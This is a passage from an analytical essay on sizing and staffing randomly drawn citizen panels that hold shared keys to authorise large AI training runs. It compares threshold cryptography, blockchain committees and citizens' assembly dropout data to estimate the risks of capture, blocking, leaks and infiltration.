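Cryptographers face the same trade-off when they divide a key among several holders. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2019 report by the US standards agency, notes that when any *k* of *n* holders are enough to use the key, it stays secret even if an attacker controls *k* − 1 of them, and the system can keep working with up to *n* − *k* missing. With a threshold of 14 of 21, the key stays secret even if an attacker controls 13 holders, and the system can keep working with up to 7 missing.

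*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) gives an example of a threshold set too high. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a learned society for cryptographers, ran an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key to the results. Reading the results required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, nobody could read the results, and the association had to run the election again, this time requiring any two of the three parts. Heise's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had evidently worried much more about collusion than about losing access themselves.

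Suppose, for illustration, that each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing a key and a separate 2 per cent chance of being corrupt. Requiring all three trustees gives a 5.9 per cent chance of a lockout and a 1 in 125,000 chance of collusion. Requiring only two gives about a 0.1 per cent chance of each. The association's new rule therefore makes collusion roughly 150 times as likely. It is still much better for electing a society's board, but it might not be for a computation that could do irreversible harm.

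### Leaks need a separate remedy

The threshold does not prevent leaks. NIST's guarantee covers only the secrecy of the key, and a hostile keyholder can still copy and leak the documents that describe a training run. The chance that at least one of the 21 members is a partisan is 57 per cent in the 4 per cent pool and over 99 per cent in the other two. Adding seats raises this chance, and NIST similarly warns that every additional holder of a key gives an attacker another target.

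The organisers could show the most sensitive material to only five members, drawn by lot for each request. In the 4 per cent pool, that would reduce the chance of a partisan seeing it from 57 to 18 per cent. In the 24 per cent pool, the chance would still be 74 per cent. The other 16 members would have to rely on what the five told them, which would give any partisan among the five a good deal of influence. If a leak would be catastrophic, citizens drawn from a pool like the second should not see the material at all.

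### Honest members make mistakes

Partisans seldom need to reach the threshold on their own, because honest members sometimes vote the same way by mistake. Suppose each honest member has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a sound request and a 20 per cent chance of approving a dangerous one. Both rates are invented. In the pool that is 24 per cent partisan, if the partisans oppose all runs, a given member's chance of refusing a sound request is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.10, or about 32 per cent. If the partisans favour all runs, a given member's chance of approving a dangerous request is about 39 per cent.

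| Seats and approvals required | Partisans block unaided | Partisans authorise unaided | Sound request fails, with honest errors | Dangerous request passes, with honest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 seats, 14 approvals | 9.8% | 1 in 36,000 | 32% | 0.9% |
| 21 seats, 12 approvals | 1.3% | 1 in 1,200 | 9% | 7% |
| 25 seats, 14 approvals | 0.6% | 1 in 2,400 | 6% | 6% |
| 41 seats, 24 approvals | 0.3% | 1 in 1 million | 6% | 0.8% |

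The case for lowering the threshold to 12 is much weaker once honest errors are counted. Lowering it makes sense only if letting a dangerous run through is less than about four times as bad as refusing a sound one, and hardly anyone who wanted a lock on frontier compute would accept that ratio.

Adding four seats while keeping the threshold at 14 follows a NIST rule that a system becomes more available when it has more components but still requires the same number to work. The rule is for components that can fail only by stopping. Members can also approve requests they should refuse, so the four extra seats add four people who might vote for a dangerous request.

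The 41-seat panel does better than the original 21-seat panel on every measure in the table. At the Good Council's rates of pay, for one weekend a month, it would cost about €590,000 a year instead of €300,000. Its main drawback is a higher risk of leaks, because in the 4 per cent pool the chance of at least one partisan member rises from 57 to 81 per cent. A designer who could keep the confidential material away from most members should prefer the larger panel. Even so, in the 38 per cent pool partisans would have a 27 per cent chance of being able to block it on their own.

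### What a larger pool changes

Sending more letters enlarges the pool, but this dilutes hostile volunteers only if their number stays fixed. If a corrupt recruiter has planted 40 agents, they become a smaller share of the pool as it grows. Partisans keep the same share, because their number rises in proportion to the letters sent, as does the number of ordinary volunteers.

| Letters sent | Volunteers, without the agents | Agents' average number of seats out of 21 | Chance of at least one agent | Chance that partisans can block |
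|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 508 | 1.5 | 80% | about 10% |
| 20,000 | 1,016 | 0.8 | 56% | about 10% |
| 40,000 | 2,032 | 0.4 | 34% | about 10% |
| 200,000 | 10,160 | 0.08 | 8% | about 10% |

The last column excludes the agents. Sending twenty times as many letters would make a leak by an agent far less likely but would not reduce the partisans' chance of blocking. The benefit against agents would disappear if they were waiting in the population for an invitation, because more letters would reach more of them and their share of the pool would stay the same.

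When more ordinary people accept, both groups make up a smaller share of the pool. If the acceptance rate among ordinary people rose from 4 to 8 per cent, the partisans' chance of blocking would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, even though the pool would less than double in size.

The designer should therefore settle the number of seats and the threshold only once it is known how many people accept. *An n/2 Byzantine node tolerate Blockchain Sharding approach* (2020) describes how RapidChain, a blockchain that lets computers join and leave freely, recalculates its committee size at regular intervals, such as once a week, because the chance of failure depends on how many computers are taking part. The organisers of a keyholder scheme could publish a rule before sending any letters, for example that they will seat 41 people instead of 21 if fewer than one in ten accepts. As with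 the quotas, they have to fix the rule before they know who has volunteered.

### When members influence each other

All these probabilities are calculated as if seats were drawn independently and members voted independently. NIST says that anyone assessing a scheme with several keyholders should ask whether the holders are independent or can interfere with one another. Citizens who meet to discuss requests will influence one another, and some may have joined as a group.

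The simpler problem is volunteers arriving together. Suppose they came in groups of three friends with the same views, and the organisers drew seven whole groups instead of 21 individuals. Partisans would then need three of the seven groups to block. In the pool that is 24 per cent partisan, their chance of blocking would be 22 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent if individuals were drawn. Their chance of being able to authorise a run would rise from 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 100. A panel of 21 people drawn in threes is only about as safe as a panel of seven. No organiser would do this on purpose, but a recruiter who filled places through personal contacts could produce something close to it.

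Persuasion after the draw can do as much damage. In the next table, each partisan has a 50% chance of permanently winning over one honest colleague.

| Partisans in the pool | Block, no persuasion | Block, with persuasion | Authorise, no persuasion | Authorise, with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.1% | negligible | 1 in 5 million |
| 24% | 9.8% | 47% | 1 in 36,000 | 3.4% |
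| 38% | 59% | 90% | 0.7% | 33% |

The even chance is also an invented figure, and it may be too high for honest people who have seen the evidence for themselves. But the table shows how sensitive the reassuring figures are to persuasion. A hostile authorisation in the 24 per cent pool becomes about 1,200 times as likely, while a block becomes only about five times as likely. The probabilities of the rarest outcomes rise most because those outcomes depended on many separate pieces of bad luck, and persuasion allows one to lead to another.

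Organisers could reduce persuasion by having members study requests at home and sign without meeting, but that would also stop a member who noticed a danger from warning the others. A reasonable compromise would be to hold moderated discussions and then collect approvals privately, so that nobody could check how a colleague had voted or reward them for it.

Uncertainty about the hostile share has a similar effect, even if members never speak to each other. Suppose the designer thinks that shares of 4, 24 and 38 per cent are equally likely. The chance that partisans can block is then the average of the chances for the three shares, which is 23 per cent. A pool with the average share, 22 per cent, would give them only about a 7 per cent chance. The risk is greater under uncertainty because a high hostile share makes every seat riskier at once. A designer should therefore calculate the risk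 for each plausible share and average the results, rather than calculate it once for the average share.

### Committees that blockchains draw at random

Blockchains have the most experience of giving power to committees drawn by lot. In Ethereum, one of the largest, people who have deposited a stake run computers called validators, which vote in committees on the state of the ledger. Benjamin Edgington's guide, eth2book.info's *Part 2*, explains how the designers chose the committee size. They assumed that an attacker controlled a third of all validators and could capture a committee by getting two-thirds of its members. They wanted the chance of this to be below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, calculated with the binomial formula that 111 members would be enough, though Edgington found that 109 would do. The designers set the minimum at 128, the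 next power of two, where the chance is about 1 in 180 trillion.

Other designs use different assumptions:

| Committee | Assumed hostile share | What counts as failure | Chance of failure | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | a third | two-thirds are hostile | 1 in a trillion | 109 enough, at least 128 used |
| Sharding design, stricter protocol | 25% | a third are hostile | 1 in a million | over 600 |
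| Sharding design, more tolerant protocol | 25% | half are hostile | 1 in a million | 80 |
| Committee drawn from 4,000 computers | just under a third | half are hostile | under 3 in 100 million | 240 |
| Algorand, ordinary step | 20% | hostile members can stop or corrupt the vote | 5 in a billion | 2,000 on average |

The two sharding designs, which divide a blockchain's work among several committees, come from *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018). The committee of 240 comes from *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021).

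These sizes depend on the gap between the hostile share of the pool and the hostile share of the committee that makes it fail. If a quarter of the pool is hostile, a committee that fails when a third of its members are hostile needs more than seven times as many members as one that fails at half. A keyholder panel has the same narrow gap when it is drawn from the 24 per cent pool and slightly more than a third of its seats can block it.

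A committee can have a much lower chance of failure without being many times larger. *chainBoost* (2024), a design for markets in which computers sell services such as storage, estimates that its committees need at least 747 to 5,595 members for a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. To make that risk 10 million times smaller, or 1 in 10 billion, they need at least 2,487 to 18,651 members, about 3.3 times as many. These sizes are probably larger than necessary, because they come from a formula that sets an upper limit on the risk instead of calculating it exactly.

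Ethereum uses far smaller committees than Algorand, partly because its calculation covers only the risk that an attacker wins two-thirds of a committee. An attacker with a third of the validators could also stop a committee of 128 from reaching two-thirds about half the time, simply by not voting. This matters less now that Ethereum's committees no longer act alone. All the committees that sit at the same time vote on the same question, and the system counts their votes together. Algorand's designers required each committee to resist both capture and blocking, which is one reason they needed about 2,000 members. They chose 10,000 for the step that makes a decision final.

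*Strict voting threshold (e.g. 99%) instead of 2/3?*, a discussion on Ethereum's research forum, includes one contributor's recollection of an idea for using a higher threshold in place of more members. A block of transactions could pass with the approval of either 42 members out of 50 or 90 out of 135, which the contributor describes as equally hard for an attacker with a third of the stake to obtain. The attacker's chance is actually about 1 in 5 trillion with the smaller committee and 1 in 370 trillion with the larger. Both are tiny, but nine members could block the committee of 50, and the attacker would almost always have nine. The larger committee is presumably meant for such cases. A keyholder panel with such a high threshold would also need a second panel as a fallback, which would double the recruitment and give an applicant two chances of approval.

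### Why citizens cannot copy these sizes

In the worked example, a panel of 2,000 would need nearly 40,000 letters even if every volunteer got a seat, and seating them all would remove the protection of choosing among them by lot. At the rates of pay used above, the panel would cost about €29 million a year. Somebody would have to brief 2,000 people on each request, and nothing they learned would stay secret. A panel of 128 would be affordable, but if only 1 per cent of the pool were hostile, it would still have a 72 per cent chance of including a leaker.

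Ethereum's committees also have a much easier job than keyholders would. Each committee votes once and then disbands, and the system draws a fresh set every 6.4 minutes, so an attacker has little time to find and bribe its members. The sync committee, which has 512 members according to Snowfork, a developer that analysed its security, serves longer, but only for about 27 hours, whereas keyholders might serve for years. Honest citizens will also often disagree about whether a training run is safe, while honest validators rarely disagree about whether a block is valid because their software applies the same rules.

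A panel of citizens can have a higher chance of capture than one in a trillion, because the organisers would draw it so seldom. At full capacity, Ethereum convenes about 168 million committees a year. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of capture, an attacker who held a third of the validators all year would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of capturing at least one. A keyholder scheme that drew one panel a year could accept a 1 in 6,500 chance of capture for that panel and have the same annual risk.

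By that standard, 41 seats would be enough even in the 24 per cent pool. If a simple majority of 21 could approve a request, partisans would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of holding the 21 seats needed to block or authorise it unaided. But with the honest errors assumed earlier, a dangerous request that partisans favoured would get through 7 per cent of the time. Restoring the threshold of 24 would cut this to 0.8 per cent, and better briefings might reduce it further.

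## Replacing members who leave and checking for signs of capture

The chances of capture calculated so far apply to the panel on the day of the draw. Some members will leave after that, and they may differ from those who stay. For example, a parent who loses childcare may be more likely to resign than a partisan who wanted a key. Organisers need a way to fill empty seats that doesn't gradually give the panel to its most determined members, and checks that would show if this was happening.

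### How many members leave

The 99-seat Irish Citizens' Assembly replaced 53 people in about 15 months. It reports that 20 of them had agreed to serve but never came to a meeting, and that the other 33 came at least once and then left. Most of those who withdrew gave personal reasons, such as illness, a relative's illness or a change of job.

The Irish Times' *Who exactly are the citizens in the Citizens' Assembly?* reported that 17 people never attended, six left after the first meeting and one left after the second. Those 24 were the only members replaced by February 2017. Later that year, one new member joined after the July meeting, two after September's and 13 after November's, when the assembly had finished its work on climate change.

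At the Irish rate, a panel of 21 would lose about 11 people in 15 months, or seven if people who never turned up are left out. That rate comes from only one assembly. Keyholders might be more committed because they would know more about the burden before accepting, though they would also serve for longer.

*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates across three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in insecure housing and people with the least education dropped out at disproportionately high rates. This is probably because illness, a late shift or a transport problem is harder to cope with on a low income. Several of these groups are also less likely to volunteer, so their departures undo part of what the quotas achieved.

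### How three departures can stop a panel

Suppose the draw gives 5 of the 21 seats to partisans who want every run refused, which is the average when they make up 24 per cent of the pool. The other 16 members can still produce the 14 approvals needed, but the panel can spare only two of them. If three leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining 13 are too few to approve a run.

A panel of 150 with the same proportions has more room for bad luck:

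| | 21 seats | 150 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals required | 14 | 100 |
| Partisans who refuse everything | 5 | 36 |
| Other members | 16 | 114 |
| Departures that make approval impossible | 3 | 15 |
| Chance of this if each other member has a 5% chance of leaving | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| Chance of this if each other member has a 10% chance of leaving | 21% | 17% |

The larger panel's advantage mostly disappears at the higher rate, because it would lose about 11 members on average and can spare only 14.

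The organisers can solve the immediate problem by filling the three seats at random from the pool. The partisans can then block on their own only if all three newcomers are also partisans, which has about a 1 per cent chance.

Lowering the threshold as members leave would be a worse remedy. If approval needed two-thirds of the remaining members, nine could unlock the compute once membership fell to 13. An attacker could make a rogue approval easier by frightening honest members away. The threshold should stay at 14. The organisers should also cancel each member's key as soon as that member leaves. If seven members left with working keys and seven newcomers received keys, any 14 of 28 keys could unlock the compute.

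### Replacements can add partisans

Over time, replacing members who leave can give partisans more seats. If seven other members leave but no partisans do, and the organisers fill each empty seat at random from the 24 per cent pool, every departure gives the partisans another chance to win a seat without risking the seats they already hold. The result is the same as drawing 28 people while still letting any eight partisans block.

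| Departures, all by members who are not partisans | Chance that partisans can block afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 7 | 33% |
| 11 | about 50% |

If partisans were as likely to leave as everyone else, the chance at any one time would stay near 10 per cent. These figures are upper estimates for the pool because they assume, unrealistically, that no partisan ever leaves. They still show that a panel can drift towards capture without a new attack.

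Fixed terms limit the drift. At the Irish rate for people who had attended, a panel would lose about three members in six months. Drawing a completely new panel twice a year would bring the risk back to 10 per cent each time and stop it from rising much above 18 per cent. But short terms require more recruitment, expose confidential material to more people, and give partisans more chances to win a blocking group outright in a draw. Anything that persuades ordinary members to stay, such as good pay and manageable hours, helps without these drawbacks.

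### Choosing alternates from past dropouts

Replacements can come from alternates, people drawn in advance to fill seats that become empty. Organisers usually have to choose them before knowing who will leave. Some draw a whole second panel under the same quotas, while others enlarge the original panel with extra people from groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues try to choose a smaller, better-matched set:

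1. They estimate each member's chance of dropping out from records of past assemblies, using the model that Flanigan and colleagues applied to volunteering.
2. They simulate departures. A panel of 21 has about 2.1 million possible sets of leavers, and a larger panel has far too many to check one by one. The computer therefore tosses a weighted coin for each member and repeats this 300 times.
3. They measure how badly the quotas would fail. If a panel should have 10 or 11 women and has only eight, the shortfall of two is divided by the upper limit of 11, giving 0.18. The total for all characteristics is the panel's misrepresentation.
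4. An optimisation program searches for the set of alternates that gives the lowest average misrepresentation over the 300 simulations, assuming that the organisers make the best use of the alternates each time.

When people actually leave, the organisers pick whichever alternates best restore the quotas.

Assos and colleagues also tried a simpler score that recorded only whether the panel met every quota. They proved that a tiny error in the dropout estimates could ruin the choice of alternates under this score. With the graded score, which measures the size of each shortfall, the harm grows only in proportion to the error.

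The evidence that the method works is promising but limited. Only seven of the 25 assemblies had records consistent enough to estimate dropout. For each of the three American assemblies, Assos and colleagues estimated dropout from the other two and tested the alternates against the people who had actually left. The full method did best in one assembly, the only one where the dropout estimates were accurate. In the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better, and in one of those only one person had dropped out.

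When Assos and colleagues assumed their estimates were correct, the method clearly beat the approaches based on current practice. With half as many alternates as panel members, it did as well as choosing replacements from the entire pool after the departures. For the keyholder panel, that would be 10 or 11 alternates.

The method assumes that people leave independently, since strangers drawn by lot have no reason to leave together. But 13 replacements joined the Irish assembly after its November meeting, which suggests that departures can cluster even without a plot, perhaps because a topic had ended or Christmas was near. Threats against a keyholder panel would make departures cluster much more strongly.

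### Preparing for the worst departures

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) describes a way to choose a panel without alternates. The panel is usually slightly larger than required, and it should still be balanced and about the right size after some members leave.

They treat the task as a game against an imaginary opponent who controls the departures. The organisers first set each volunteer's chance of selection. The opponent then chooses the most damaging departures, and may make several people leave together. But the opponent must keep each person's chance of leaving within a set margin of the estimate, and cannot change the expected number of leavers in the whole pool. With a margin of 15 percentage points, someone with an estimated 10 per cent chance of leaving could have any chance from 0 to 25 per cent.

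The organisers then change the chances of selection to reduce the damage, which is the largest miss on any single quota (panel size counts as a quota). The opponent responds again. After many rounds, the average of the organisers' choices is close to the best possible. A final lottery uses these chances to pick a panel without changing any volunteer's chance of selection.

In a 2026 conference paper, Gambhir and colleagues tested the method on six Australian assemblies with panels of 41 to 52 people. In five of the six, the expected panel size after departures was nearer the target than with a version of the earlier method adapted to choose whole panels. Even with the method, one panel meant to have 49 members would have had about 63.

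The new method represented groups better when the dropout estimates were badly wrong, but often did worse when the estimates were good, partly because the final lottery added error. Greatly overestimating the errors in the dropout estimates also tended to worsen representation more than underestimating them.

The experiments used a weaker opponent than the theory does, because the full version was too slow to run. In the tests, members left independently of one another, with probabilities chosen to do the most harm, so no test included an organised walkout.

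### Which method suits a panel with an attacker

French and Laver (2009) discuss withdrawal as a way to sabotage a citizens' jury. Laver had helped organise one in Dublin on whether to incinerate waste. According to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' jury brings in its verdict*, 56 people, weighted to reflect the local electorate, spent most of a Sunday hearing experts on both sides and decided against incineration. If the supporters of incineration on such a jury walked out before the end, the rest could still give a verdict, but it would look one-sided.

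On a keyholder panel, a walkout could stop a decision. But a partisan who resigns has no more power to block it than one who stays and refuses, and if the organisers have alternates, the seat will probably go to someone more open-minded. Resigning to sabotage a decision would work best just before an urgent deadline, when a replacement would have no time to study the request. In a milder version of this problem, the chair of the Irish assembly stopped replacing members after February 2017 because newcomers could not catch up on the abortion material with only two weekends left. Keyholder alternates should therefore complete the same training as members, but should not see confidential documents until they take a seat.

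Both methods measure how well the panel represents the groups named in the quotas, and neither was designed to limit the number of hostile members. Gambhir and colleagues come closer to what a keyholder panel needs, because their theory allows for members leaving together and lets organisers limit how likely any one volunteer is to be selected. The method of Assos and colleagues is deterministic, and in all six Australian assemblies the adapted version made some volunteers certain of selection and gave others no chance. Assos and colleagues warn that a predictable route onto the panel through the alternates could make manipulation much easier. An attacker could place an agent among the alternates and then threaten a member into resigning.

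But enlarging the panel means giving keys to people who may not be needed. If fewer members leave than expected, the extra members make it easier to collect 14 approvals and increase the risk of a leak. Alternates need no keys until they take a seat. Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that organisers can decide which alternates to use after seeing who has left.

A panel of 21 should probably have 21 alternates, drawn by the same lottery and quotas. This is more than the 10 or 11 that the dropout model suggests, but it would also cover a walkout. When a seat becomes empty, the organisers should draw the replacement at random from the alternates who would keep the panel within its quotas, so that nobody knows in advance who is next. The panel would be slightly less representative than with the optimised choice, but unpredictability matters more here.

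### Comparing the people at each stage

A panel that meets its quotas for age and region will match the census on both by design, so checking them reveals little about self-selection. It is more useful to ask members about things that played no part in the draw, such as their trust in government, their interest in AI, or whether they think large training runs should stop.

| Groups compared | What a large difference suggests |
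|---|---|
| Volunteers and the public | Some kinds of people accepted more often |
| Members and volunteers | The quotas shifted opinion, or somebody interfered with the draw |
| Members who left and members who stayed | Self-selection continued after the draw |

Researchers made the first comparison for France's climate convention, checking its members against an outside survey of 1,003 people for two suspected biases (Giraudet 2024). They found that the members were greener than the public but not noticeably more left-wing. An organiser who had asked only about party politics would have missed the difference that mattered for the convention's subject.

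A survey of the public does not show why people refused, so the organisers should also put the same questions to a random sample of people who declined. More than half of the non-participants Jacquet phoned in Belgium agreed to talk, which suggests this is feasible. People who ignore invitations may ignore questionnaires too, so the organisers should pay for replies and report how many answered. The secretariat of the Irish Citizens' Assembly has said it will analyse statistically what influences responses to its invitations.

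Looking for people who know each other is a more sensitive check. Suppose that in a country of 250 million adults, each knows 1,000 of the others. Two adults drawn at random then have a 4 in a million chance of knowing each other. A panel of 21 contains 210 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair know each other is about 1 in 1,200. The pool of 1,016 volunteers contains over half a million pairs, of which about two would know each other by chance. One such pair on the panel would therefore justify an investigation, but two or three in the pool would not. The expected numbers would be higher if the organisers had concentrated their invitations in a few towns.

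Agents who know each other will deny it, so the independent body that checks the invitation list should also compare volunteers' addresses, employers and the recruiter who spoke to each of them. It should apply the same checks to replacements, because the seven people improperly recruited in Ireland all joined as replacements. The Irish assembly also asked potential members twice whether they had campaigned on its topics or intended to, and excluded anyone who said yes, which keeps out only campaigners who answer honestly.

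When members leave, the independent body should ask them privately whether anyone threatened them or offered them money. It should also investigate when several members resign in the same month, although this doesn't prove intimidation. Even if seven members left a 21-seat panel at random times over 15 months, there would be about a 1 in 8 chance of three or more leaving in the same month.

The organisers should publish the number of people at each stage, the questions, the results and the replies from those who declined. Ireland published the names of all 152 people who had been members. A keyholder panel should publish totals instead, and avoid breakdowns detailed enough to identify any of its 21 members.

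### A test for a skewed pool

Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 surveyed adults want all large training runs stopped. The organisers ask the 1,016 volunteers the same question, and 140 of them, or 13.8 per cent, agree. Some difference would arise by chance even if the two groups were alike.

To test this, the organisers first combine the groups, which gives a share of 240/2,016, or 11.9 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such samples typically varies by chance, is

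√(0.119 × 0.881 × (1/1,016 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0144, or 1.44 percentage points.

The difference of 3.8 points is 2.6 times the standard error. If the volunteers and the public held the same views, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The pool is therefore probably skewed towards people who want the runs stopped. The test does not measure how many of the 140 would refuse to change their minds.

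The organisers should choose their questions before they see any answers. If they test 20 unrelated questions and treat every result with a probability below 5 per cent as a warning, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

The same test is nearly useless for detecting a few planted agents. About 102 of the 1,016 volunteers should want the runs stopped if the pool matches the survey. The test would give a warning at the usual 5 per cent level only if the count reached 130. Two agents who answered honestly would raise the count to about 104, and agents would probably hide their views anyway.

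Testing the panel itself is harder still. If 10 per cent of the population holds the view, about two of the 21 members should hold it, and six would have to hold it before the excess was clearly more than chance. The small numbers also weaken comparisons between members who leave and those who stay. If five members are partisans and seven members leave, there is a 10 per cent chance that all five partisans stay, even if they are as likely to leave as anyone else. Organisers would need to combine records from several panels to see the pattern.

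Mock requests could reveal more about individual members. If an honest member has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a sound request and makes each mistake independently, the chance of that member refusing six sound mock requests in a row is one in a million. But a cautious member might make the same mistake repeatedly, so a run of refusals would not prove bad faith. Letting organisers dismiss people for their votes would also allow them to remove honest critics. A partisan who refuses everything would still stand out, but an infiltrator waiting to influence a single decision could avoid notice by answering every mock request correctly.
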